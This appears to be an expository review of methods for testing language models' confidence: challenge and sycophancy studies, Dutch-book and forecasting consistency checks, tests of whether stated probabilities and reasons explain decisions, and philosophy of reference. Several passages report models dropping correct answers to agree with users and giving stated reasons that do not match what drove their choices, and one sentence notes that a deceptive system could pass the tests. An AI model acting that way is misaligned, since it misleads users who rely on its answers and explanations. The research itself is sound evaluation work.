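When a tester follows every answer with a scripted challenge, the system usually doesn't know that the challenge is automatic. In ordinary conversation, people object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. If a user objects to 60% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, an objection is four times as likely when the answer is wrong. A system that was 90% confident should then drop to 69%. One that was 70% confident should drop to 37% and, if there are only two options, change its answer. The tester therefore can't treat every drop in confidence after a challenge as a fault unless the system knows that the challenge is automatic.

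Even so, a system can react so strongly to a challenge that it does worse than if it had ignored the user. Qwen2.5-7B initially got 119 of Tran's 200 questions right. After "I think that's wrong", it changed 71 of those to wrong answers and corrected only 12 of its 81 errors. Tran challenged every answer, which unfairly penalizes a model for treating an objection as evidence of an error. But if the same rates held with the more selective user described above, the model would still correct about 7 errors and change about 11 right answers to wrong ones.

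A tester can state how reliable the other party is instead of guessing what the system assumes about its user. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for each of 2,000 cities. They then told it about another language model, which they had made up, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. They said this model had chosen the same option as Gemma or the opposite one, or they hid its choice. Gemma could see its own first answer in half of the conditions, and "xx" replaced it in the rest.

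With its first answer hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice 2.58 times as strongly as it should have under Bayes' rule, and to supporting advice 1.1 times as strongly, which is about right. Even when the adviser was only 50% accurate on a two-option question, no better than a coin toss, Gemma switched to the adviser's answer more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 77%.

Gemma was less likely to change its mind when it could see its first answer. After opposing advice, it did so in 39% of cases when the answer was visible and 85% when it was hidden. When it received no advice, seeing the answer made it overconfident by 21 points. This effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues attributed the answer to a different model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) similarly reports that six open models gave their own answers up to 26% more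 confidence than identical answers from a user. A new conversation is therefore a poor control for a challenge, because it removes the system's earlier answer as well as the user's comment.

The overreaction Kumaran and colleagues found is compatible with the sluggishness Imran and colleagues found. Gemma had been trained to respond to users and received explicit disagreement, while Imran's models had no such training and received a passing remark. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences makes models too deferential, though they did not test this. Their confidence figures also come from token probabilities, which are not interchangeable with stated confidence, according to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. A tester should therefore not assume that a stated percentage would move 2.58 times too far.

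A challenge can also help by prompting the system to check its work. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of control replies, but in 70% to 91% of replies to most of the polite challenges and opinions. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with calculations ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without showing any new work, and a fairly confident opinion made it abandon right answers more often than wrong ones. The tester has to count changes towards the truth and away from it separately, because the total number of changed answers would not distinguish these two reactions.

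*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a standard that evaluators can apply without knowing how informative the challenge is. Some models defer to users more than others, but no model should defer more often on answers in which it is more confident. Huang and Zhang's results on the moral stories mostly fit this standard. A fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when a model's separate verdicts on a story had been divided than when they had been unanimous.

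### Yielding to the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user's view, distorts measurements of confidence whenever the tester reveals an opinion before recording the answer. Tran separated the effect of an objection from that of a suggested answer. When the user simply stated the correct answer, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 57 of its 81 errors. When the user stated a plausible wrong answer, it abandoned 77 of its 119 correct answers. These rates, 70% and 65%, are so close that accepting a correction is poor evidence that the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. A tester should suggest wrong answers as often as right ones and compare how often the system accepts each.

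Supplying documents only partly solves the problem. Tran took questions that four models still got wrong when asked a second time, and gave the models a sentence retrieved from a document about each question. Sentences that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors. Sentences without the answer corrected at most 16%, and in the worst case they overturned 70% of answers that had been right. The models often reacted to text that looked like evidence but did not answer the question.

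Pressure can change a model's answers and also make its confidence less reliable. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) separately for each turn. After a persuasive message, the ECE of Llama 3.1-8B's stated confidence on trivia questions rose from 0.22 to 0.42, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.44 to 0.58. Gemma 2 9B's rose only from 0.26 to 0.31. When they measured Llama's confidence with token probabilities instead, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one in an average of 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence increased. In these cases, a user who took growing confidence as a sign of getting closer to the truth would be misled.

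Results from one kind of pressure may not carry over to another. On Huang and Zhang's moral stories, the share of verdicts GPT-5 mini changed rose by 38 percentage points after an opposing opinion, but by only 5 after a mild challenge that gave no opinion. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across ten models, how a model ranked under opposing opinions had almost no relation to how it ranked under mild challenges. Findings on tone differ between studies. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models yielded more to aggressive challenges, whereas Huang and Zhang found that insults had less effect on models than polite challenges did.

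The format of the question can also make a model appear to change its mind. When Huang and Zhang asked for yes-or-no answers, pressure often made models more likely to say "no", whether the question was "Was the action wrong?" or "Was the action acceptable?" A tester who used only the first wording would mistake some of those replies for changed moral judgments. Asking both versions and averaging the results removes much of this error, but not all of it, because a model that already answers "no" to one version every time cannot say "no" to it more often.

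## Checking stated probabilities against each other and against choices

A tester can use the rules of probability to find faults in a system's stated probabilities without knowing the right answers, because if two probabilities contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. A tester can also compare a stated probability with the decision the system makes about the same case, to see whether the system could have based the decision on that probability.

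### Bets with a guaranteed loss

Suppose a chatbot gives a 60% chance that the composer John Williams was born in 1932 and, in another conversation, a 55% chance that he was not. Exactly one of these claims is true, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%.

Suppose the chatbot will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if a claim is true, at a price equal to the probability it gave that claim. The tester sells it both tickets for $0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15$. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the chatbot gets back 1 and loses 0.15, whatever year Williams was born. If the probabilities had added up to 0.85, the tester would have bought both tickets and made the same profit.

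Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a tester can make a Dutch book against a set of probabilities exactly when the probabilities are incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution could produce all of them. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using this theorem to test language models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) works out the bets for other kinds of error, such as giving a claim a higher probability than something it implies. If the chatbot gives 60% to "born in 1932" but only 50% to "born in the 1930s", the tester sells it a ticket on 1932, buys one on the 1930s and gains at least 0.10.

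The chatbot never places these bets, so the loss only measures how badly its numbers conflict. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the Dutch book argument to answers from separate conversations, and concludes that incoherent reports mean either that the beliefs violate the rules of probability or that the reports do not convey them faithfully. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) shows how much the method of reporting can matter. Qwen3.8-27B's violation of the negation rule was 0.293 when calculated from the probability of the first token, but 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities in text.

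Both questions must also name the composer, since 60% and 55% would not conflict if they were about different composers. *Revealed Rationality* recommends giving the model one fixed role for the whole test, such as a weather forecaster, because it is unclear whether probabilities given in different roles should agree.

### The law of total probability

A probability can also conflict with the parts that should make it up. Suppose a system gives a 50% chance that an orchestra will cancel an outdoor concert. In separate conversations, it gives a 40% chance of rain, an 80% chance of cancellation if it rains and a 20% chance if it stays dry. By the law of total probability, the chance of cancellation should be

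$$0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.44$$

The previous section used this law to test how a system updates over time. Here it applies to probabilities the system gives based on the same background information.

The gap of 0.06 also allows a Dutch book. The tester sells the system a ticket on cancellation for 0.50. The tester then buys two conditional tickets, one for 0.80 that counts only if it rains and one for 0.20 that counts only if it stays dry, with a refund otherwise. Whichever conditional ticket counts will cancel out the payout on the first ticket, so only the prices matter. A further bet on rain evens out the result:

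| Tester's bets | Profit if it rains | Profit if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| The three tickets on cancellation | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| 0.6 of a ticket on rain, at a price of 0.40 per ticket | +0.36 | −0.24 |
| Total | +0.06 | +0.06 |

A gap this small could come from random variation. If the system's answer to the first question ranges from 45% to 55% across attempts, a single set of four answers is weak evidence. The tester should repeat each question and check whether the gap between the averages is larger than chance would explain.

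### Consistency checks for forecasters

These tests are particularly useful for forecasts, whose right answers nobody knows yet. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed them for systems whose answers people cannot verify. In one example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup should give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it does not, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the check cannot show which.

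Fluri and colleagues found GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 very inconsistent. For example, the models sometimes forecast that a sporting record would be worse in a later year. In rare cases, even Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person, evaluated a position very differently after a rotation of the board that could not affect the game.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the approach to ten checks. They generated sets of related questions, put each question to the forecaster separately and measured the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. Their measure assumes a market whose prices follow a logarithmic rule. If $p$ is the probability of a claim and $q$ that of its negation, the guaranteed profit is

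$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

This score is zero when $p + q = 1$ and about 0.023 for the pair (0.60, 0.55). The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both have sums that differ from 1 by 0.10, but the first scores 0.010 and the second 0.057. The rule penalises the second pair more because calling an 11% chance 1% is a bigger mistake than calling a 50% chance 60%.

Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the profit was at least 0.01. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed five of the checks on questions from forecasting websites. The last two columns give the correlation between violations of each check and the Brier score across the forecasters they tested, first for these questions and then for questions based on news articles. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

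| Check | Rule | o1-mini failures | Correlation, websites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | $P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$ | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Equivalent questions get equal probabilities | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If $A$ implies $B$, then $P(A) \le P(B)$ | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
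| Total probability | $P(A)$ equals the weighted sum of its parts | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

Only the conditional check was strongly related to accuracy on both sets. One reason may be that a forecaster can easily pass some of the others without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and total probability checks, but fails the conditional check because $0.5 \times 0.5$ is 0.25, not 0.5. Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters, and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

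Making a forecaster more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, but saw no reliable improvement in accuracy or on the other checks. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model to forecast better reduced its consistency violations by 15% overall but increased its negation violations by 46%.

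*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer forecaster, GPT-5.1 with access to news searches, still gave inconsistent probabilities when asked related questions separately. Its mean squared error on the negation rule was 0.047, a typical gap of about 22 percentage points. The researchers then trained a smaller model to revise the probabilities for each group of related questions together, using GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning. This reduced violations by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. An untrained model given the same task removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse.

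*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did not find widespread inconsistency. It reports excellent scores for most models on two checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for outcomes that imply others. Both checks compare probabilities for different outcomes of the same event, whereas Paleka and colleagues asked each question separately. Models may give more consistent probabilities when they consider the outcomes together.

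### The largest guaranteed profit

Checking one rule at a time can miss conflicts that involve several probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead have a computer search for the most profitable set of bets against all of a model's answers. Let $p_i$ be the stated probability of claim $i$, $b_i$ the amount bet on it (negative for a bet against it) and $M_{ij}$ equal to 1 if claim $i$ is true in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. The measure is

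$$\ell = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j\; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

The search looks for the bets with the highest worst-case profit. The total stake must be capped at 1 because anyone with a Dutch book could otherwise increase the profit without limit by betting more. For the chatbot's 60% and 55%, the best bets are half a unit against each claim, which guarantee a profit of 0.075. That figure is also the smallest correction needed to make the two probabilities coherent, since lowering both by 0.075 gives 0.525 and 0.475.

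Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models a stock's returns over the previous 60 days. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked separately for the probability of each of the 14 combinations of one, two or three ranges. In one case, a model gave 40.00% to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 38.33% to a rise of up to one standard deviation, and 81.67% to either. The first two add up to only 78.33%, so someone betting against the model at these probabilities could guarantee a profit of 0.011.

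The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherence does not guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

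Coherence also depended on the prompt. Giving GPT-OSS-120B a count of the past returns in each range made its answers more coherent, but telling it to count them itself and then adjust the results made them much less coherent. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the guaranteed profit about tenfold. A tester should therefore report the prompt with the coherence score, and also the set of questions, because adding questions can raise the measured profit but never lower it.

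### Whether a probability explains a decision

A system could state coherent probabilities and ignore them when it acts. The answer-or-pass tests described earlier checked for this by setting the payoffs, but a system may not care about the points it is offered. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a test that does not require the tester to know how the system values outcomes.

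In one test, researchers describe a patient and ask a model for the probability of a medical condition. In a separate conversation, they give the same description and ask whether the model can decide and what it would decide if it had to. Its answers give three possible actions: diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Because the conversations are separate, the model cannot see its stated probability when it decides.

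Let $p$ be the stated probability, $a$ the action and $\theta$ the true diagnosis, which is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise. The main proposition is that if $p$ is the belief behind the action, then

$$a \perp \theta \mid p$$

Among patients with the same stated probability, the action and the diagnosis are therefore independent, so knowing one does not help predict the other.

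The proof assumes that the action depends only on the agent's belief and on random influences unrelated to the patient's condition. Among patients for whom the belief is the same, only the random influences can make the actions differ, and these carry no information about who is ill. This holds even if the belief is inaccurate. If a model believes that each patient in a group has a 70% chance of being ill, but only 40% of them are, the share who are ill should still be 40% among the patients for whom it takes each action.

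Suppose a model states a 30% probability of illness for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses illness in 40 patients, of whom 20 are ill, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 10 are ill. The illness rate is 50% in the first group and 17% in the second. The model's decisions separate ill patients from healthy ones better than its stated probability does, so it must be acting on more than that probability.

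A model can fail this test without hiding anything. If it acts on beliefs of 25% and 35% but rounds both to 30%, its actions will contain information that the stated number lacks. Random variation in the stated number has the same effect. The proof also assumes that the value of an action depends only on the diagnosis. A model that is more willing to diagnose older patients than younger ones it considers equally likely to be ill could fail the test while reporting its beliefs honestly. Yamin and colleagues accept this assumption because without it any behaviour could count as rational.

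### The monotonicity test

A belief that guides action should also move decisions in a consistent direction. Take just two actions, diagnosing the condition and ruling it out. If $u_1$ is the advantage of diagnosing a patient who is ill and $u_0$ the advantage, usually negative, of diagnosing one who is healthy, the expected advantage is

$$\Delta(p) = p\,u_1 + (1-p)\,u_0 = u_0 + p\,(u_1 - u_0)$$

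This is a straight line, so as $p$ rises, the expected advantage can only keep rising, keep falling or stay the same. Random influences make individual choices less predictable, but the diagnosis rate still does not change direction as $p$ rises. A model that diagnoses 20% of patients at a stated probability of 10%, 70% at 50% and 40% at 90% would therefore fail, provided there are enough patients to rule out chance.

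With three actions, Yamin and colleagues give each action $a$ a weight $d_a$ for how much more valuable it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. If $q_a(p)$ is the share of decisions that are $a$ at stated probability $p$, the average weight $\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a$ must not fall as $p$ rises. The tester does not know the weights, so a computer searches for any set that satisfies the rule. This makes the test lenient, because a model could pass even if it became less likely to diagnose a condition as its stated probability of that condition rose. Some set of weights would be consistent with that behavior.

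### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested four models: GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The tasks were to detect structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The heart disease and diabetes tasks used real patient records, and the fever and colic tasks used probability models built by a pediatrician. Each of the 16 pairings of model and task had 200 cases, repeated five times.

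All 16 pairings violated the independence condition. Recalibrating the stated probabilities made no difference to this result.

To measure the size of the violations, Yamin and colleagues trained one statistical model to predict the diagnosis from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from the probability and the action. The table shows the percentage by which adding the action reduced the prediction error. Negative values mean adding the action made the predictions slightly worse.

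| | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 |

The improvement was statistically clear in eight pairings, including all four on heart disease, but close to zero in many of the others. For GPT-5 on diabetes, the stated probability captured nearly all the useful information in the decision, whereas Llama's probabilities left out a lot. A good result on one task therefore does not show that a model's probabilities explain its decisions on another.

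Models did better on the monotonicity test. Decisions clearly moved in a consistent direction in nine pairings, and six more were compatible with monotonicity. Only the pairing of Llama with fever clearly violated it.

Yamin and colleagues also checked the law of total probability by asking the models for the chance of the condition overall, the chance of each value of another patient characteristic, and the chance of the condition given each value. The models were usually much less coherent than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this check, so a tester cannot substitute one for the other.

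### What passing the tests can establish

These tests can refute the claim that a stated probability is the belief behind a decision, but they cannot confirm it. Yamin and colleagues describe an agent that states a random probability and then takes an unrelated random action. Its actions contain no information about the diagnosis, so it satisfies the independence condition without having any belief about the patient.

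A system that passes both tests might still be misreporting its beliefs. Suppose a model halves every probability before stating it. Patients it believes have a 60% probability are all given 30% instead, so patients are grouped and ordered as before, and neither test would detect the change. Yamin and colleagues prove that a system passes both tests exactly when its behaviour on the tested cases matches that of some roughly rational agent who believes the stated probabilities. They acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also match such an agent's behaviour.

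Wilder, a co-author of the study, is more positive in *do llms have beliefs*, arguing that strong models come close enough to the conditions that it is useful to describe them as having beliefs, at least on such simple tasks. Wilder holds that some standard of rational behaviour is needed, because sufficiently strange beliefs and preferences could explain anything a system does. Wilder leaves open whether the beliefs would belong to the model or to the model with a particular prompt, which matters when different prompts produce answers that no single agent could consistently hold.

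*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) questions whether the standard of coherence applies to every language model. A toaster does not break the rules of rationality, because they don't apply to it. The paper argues that the same holds for a model trained only to predict text, since the function of its internal states is to match the text rather than to be true. Further training that rewards truthfulness can change this. In either case, a user who relies on the model's probabilities has a reason to care about coherence, because contradictory probabilities can lead to contradictory decisions.

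### Whether a stated reason explains a choice

Chatbots often give reasons for their decisions, and a tester can also compare those reasons with their choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, each better than the other on at least one attribute, and name the attribute that mattered most. In one version the options were drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Other versions used public policies and software.

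Freedman and Toni inferred how much each attribute mattered from a model's choices on 400 problems. For attribute $f$, let $d_f$ be the number of levels by which option A beats option B. They fitted weights $\beta_f$ in a logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f\, d_f$$

The inferred driver of a choice is the attribute that adds most to the predicted choice. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety, 0.4 for durability and 0.3 for adherence, and $\beta_0$ is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels better on durability and one level worse on safety. The contributions are 1.5, 0.8 and −1.0, which sum to 1.3 and give a 79% chance of choosing A. Efficacy is the inferred driver, so if a model chose A and named durability as its reason, the stated reason would not match the inferred one.

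The tests covered GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. On 100 new problems, the regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, so the choices followed a fairly stable pattern. The attribute a model named matched the one inferred to drive its choices only 61.0% of the time.

The 61.0% partly reflects errors in the regression. Freedman and Toni defined the driver as the main attribute in favour of the option the regression predicted, but in about a fifth of cases the model chose the other option. A sensible reason for that choice would not match the driver. Some other mismatches occurred when two attributes contributed almost equally. When Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the model's actual choice, the stated reason differed from it in 42.0% of the cases where the two leading attributes were closest, but in only 11.0% of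 those where they were furthest apart. But some matches could be luck, because at most three of the four attributes can favour the chosen option.

Freedman and Toni ran a more direct test by removing an attribute and checking whether the choice changed, in 314 cases where the stated reason and the inferred driver differed. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for removing the attribute the model had named. Some choices would have changed anyway, because the models did not always repeat their answers, but this applies to both figures. In these cases, a tester could often identify what mattered better from the model's earlier choices than from its explanation.

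When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases, so they were not naming attributes at random. Extended reasoning brought the stated reasons of GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B closer to the inferred drivers of their choices in all three versions of the task. It had the opposite effect for Ministral-3-14B, although that comparison used two separately trained versions of the model.

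## Why behaviour leaves reference open

The tests of confidence described so far assume that the tester knows what the system's answers are about. When a chatbot says that John Williams was born in 1932, a few more questions will usually reveal which musician it means. But some philosophers have argued that no amount of questioning can fix what a word refers to. Their arguments were originally about people, and apply to the tester's words as much as to the chatbot's.

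### Quine's linguist

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Look, a rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in other situations. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the speaker answers "Evet" (yes) when another rabbit appears and "York" (no) when an owl does.

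Suppose the speaker says yes to "Gavagai" on exactly the occasions when the linguist would say yes to "There is a rabbit." Although the two sentences match, the word "gavagai" might still apply to something other than rabbits, such as undetached rabbit parts (an ear still on its rabbit, for example) or rabbit stages, which are brief segments of a rabbit's life. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are some of its parts and one of its stages, so the speaker would give the same answers in each case. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it.

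The linguist could point to the ear, then to the foot, and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" Because an ear and a foot are different parts, a yes would rule out "rabbit part" as the meaning, but only if the native phrase the linguist translates as "is the same as" does mean that. The phrase might instead mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case the speaker should say yes even if "gavagai" means a rabbit part.

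Quine accepted that translators would sensibly choose "rabbit", but claimed that no fact makes this choice correct. He argued that the only relevant facts are about how speakers are disposed to behave, and these fit every candidate translation. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never singles out one theory in any science, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation has a further problem, because rival translations would remain even after we had settled on a complete theory of nature. This reply works only if nothing in nature besides speakers' dispositions, such as the history of a word, bears on what the word refers to.

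### Evans on combining predicates

In 1975 Gareth Evans argued that the strange translations break down when words combine. The philosopher Robert Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, sets out the argument for rabbit parts. Suppose the speakers call a white rabbit a "white gavagai" but refuse to say this of a brown rabbit with one white foot. If "gavagai" applies to rabbit parts, the linguist has to decide what their word for "white" applies to:

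| "White" applies to | Problem |
|---|---|
| White things | The brown rabbit's foot is white and is a rabbit part, so it counts as a white gavagai. |
| Parts of white rabbits | White houses no longer count as white. |
| Parts of any white thing | The foot's toes are parts of a white thing, so they count as white gavagais. |

Jerry Fodor proposed a similar test with the word "ear". The tip of a rabbit's ear is an undetached part of both a rabbit and an ear. If "rabbit" and "ear" applied to undetached parts of rabbits and ears, speakers should agree that the tip is both a rabbit and an ear.

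A tester could ask a chatbot questions like these, and sensible answers would rule out the simplest rabbit-part interpretation, but a more complicated one could survive. The linguist might decide that "white" before a noun means "part of a white one", so that a "white gavagai" is any part of a white rabbit. Evans thought that a theory of meaning should be simple, which counts against such rules, but he conceded that the argument did not show that every strange translation must fail. Williams constructs detailed interpretations of a fragment of English in which "rabbit" applies to stages or parts, to test how well they account for adjectives and tenses.

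### Putnam's permutation argument

Hilary Putnam used a more general method that Evans's reply cannot touch. Suppose a chatbot calls the composer "John C", the guitarist "John G" and one of the guitarist's instruments "Guitar 1", and imagine that these are the only three things in the world. Now move every referent along by one place, from the composer to the guitarist, from the guitarist to the guitar and from the guitar to the composer. Do the same to everything the predicates apply to:

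| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "John C" | the composer | the guitarist |
| "John G" | the guitarist | the guitar |
| "Guitar 1" | the guitar | the composer |
| "was born in 1932" | the composer | the guitarist |
| "is a musician" | the composer, the guitarist | the guitarist, the guitar |
| "plays" | the guitarist plays the guitar | the guitar "plays" the composer |

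"John C was born in 1932" is true on both interpretations. On the shifted one, "John C" refers to the guitarist, and "was born in 1932" applies to him. "John G was born in 1932" is false on both, since the shifted interpretation makes "John G" refer to the guitar, and the shifted predicate does not apply to it. "John G plays Guitar 1" is still true, and "Every musician plays Guitar 1" is still false.

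The same trick works for a world of any size. Let $f$ be a permutation, a rule that assigns each object to exactly one object with none left over. If a name refers to $n$ and a predicate applies to the set $S$, the new interpretation has the name refer to $f(n)$ and the predicate apply to $f[S]$, the set of objects that $f$ assigns to members of $S$. Then

$$f(n) \in f[S] \iff n \in S$$

so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built from simple ones with "not", "and", "every" or "some" keep theirs too.

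Testing the chatbot in different circumstances would not expose the shift either. On the shifted interpretation, "John C was born in 1932" is true if the object that $f$ maps to the guitarist, namely the composer, was born in 1932. If the composer had been born in 1930, the sentence would therefore be false on both interpretations. Williams (2012) points out in *Davidson on reference* that a suitable permutation could even make "Aristotle" refer to a small furry creature on Alpha Centauri without changing what it takes for any sentence to be true.

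Evans's tests cannot detect a permutation because it preserves every overlap between predicates. If the same permutation shifts what "white" and "rabbit" apply to, the objects to which both words now apply are exactly those that replace the white rabbits. The tests do count against the rabbit-part interpretation, because it replaces each rabbit with many parts instead of one other object.

Asking the chatbot what it means by "John C" does not help. It will say that the name refers to the composer, but the permutation can also reinterpret "refers to" and "the composer". It can reinterpret the tester's own words too, so the argument gives no special reason to doubt a machine. Reynolds's *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference* notes that Quine also came to favour a version of the argument. Putnam did not accept that reference is so indeterminate. According to PhilPapers' *The model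 theoretic argument*, he meant the absurd result to refute metaphysical realism. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, describes metaphysical realism as the view that even an ideal theory might be false.

### Davidson on charity and common objects

Donald Davidson considered an interpreter who, like Quine's linguist, starts with no knowledge of a language. The interpreter notes when speakers accept each sentence and, by a principle of charity, looks for an interpretation on which they are mostly right and consistent. This rules out some mistaken interpretations. For example, charity counts against taking "John C" to refer to the guitarist while "was born in 1932" keeps its usual meaning, because the chatbot would then be wrong about the birth year.

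Charity cannot rule out the full permutation, because it makes exactly the same sentences true as the usual interpretation. Davidson accepted this result. As Williams explains, he thought that the purpose of assigning referents was to work out when whole sentences are true, and that there was no further fact about which assignment was correct.

Davidson later gave a larger role to two speakers who respond to a common object and to each other's responses. If a tester and a chatbot both describe the same photograph of a rabbit, and each adjusts to what the other says, they are unlikely to be talking about a creature on Alpha Centauri, because neither is responding to it. However, both are responding to the rabbit's parts as much as to the rabbit, so Quine's problem remains. In a conversation without pictures, they both have only text in front of them, and the composer is connected to that text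 only through a long series of earlier writers and speakers.

### Lewis on natural referents

Lewis thought that the permutation argument had to contain a mistake because its conclusion was incredible. He proposed that some things and classes are more eligible than others to be referents, because their boundaries follow real similarities in nature. The best interpretation balances making what speakers say true against assigning eligible referents. In the example, "is a musician" usually applies to two people, but on the shifted interpretation it applies to a person and a guitar. Both interpretations make the same sentences true, but the usual one is better because it assigns more eligible referents.

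Putnam objected that any such constraint is just more theory. If Lewis writes "Referents must be eligible", a permutation can reinterpret "eligible" so that the sentence comes out true. Lewis replied that the referents must actually be eligible, however the sentence about them is interpreted. This seems right, since builders who need a bridge to hold ten tonnes cannot meet that requirement by redefining "ten tonnes".

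Nature may not rank classes in this way, and Putnam called the idea "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Even if Lewis was right, the ranking does little to solve Quine's problem, since Lewis admitted that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only slightly less eligible than rabbits, if at all. Schwarz also doubts that Lewis endorsed the whole theory of meaning that readers have drawn from this paper.

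If a theory like this is correct, behaviour is better evidence than the permutation argument suggests. When a chatbot uses "rabbit" as the tester does, in the same world and with the same classes available, the best interpretation of the word will usually be the same for both.

### Reference through history

A different response is that words get their referents from their history. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke described how someone might name a person and the name might then spread from speaker to speaker. Later speakers can refer to that person even if they know almost nothing about them. Kripke added that each new speaker must intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they heard it from.

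Before devising the permutation argument, Putnam argued for a similar view of words like "water". He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have had identical thoughts about the liquid around them. Yet "water" referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Putnam (1973) used such cases to argue against the assumption that understanding a word just means being in a certain psychological state. Philosophers usually call his view a causal theory of reference, although Hacking notes that Putnam preferred "historical" or "collective".

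A causal history rules out most permutations, because the chatbot's use of "John C" does not trace back to the guitarist in the right way. It is less helpful with "gavagai" since, as Williams observes, anything a rabbit causes people to say is also causally linked to the rabbit's stages and parts.

### Do language models' words refer?

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this account to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They argue that the strings of symbols a model is trained on have histories of use that connect them to things in the world. This is their reply to the argument that a model trained only on text can't refer to anything because it has received only strings of symbols.

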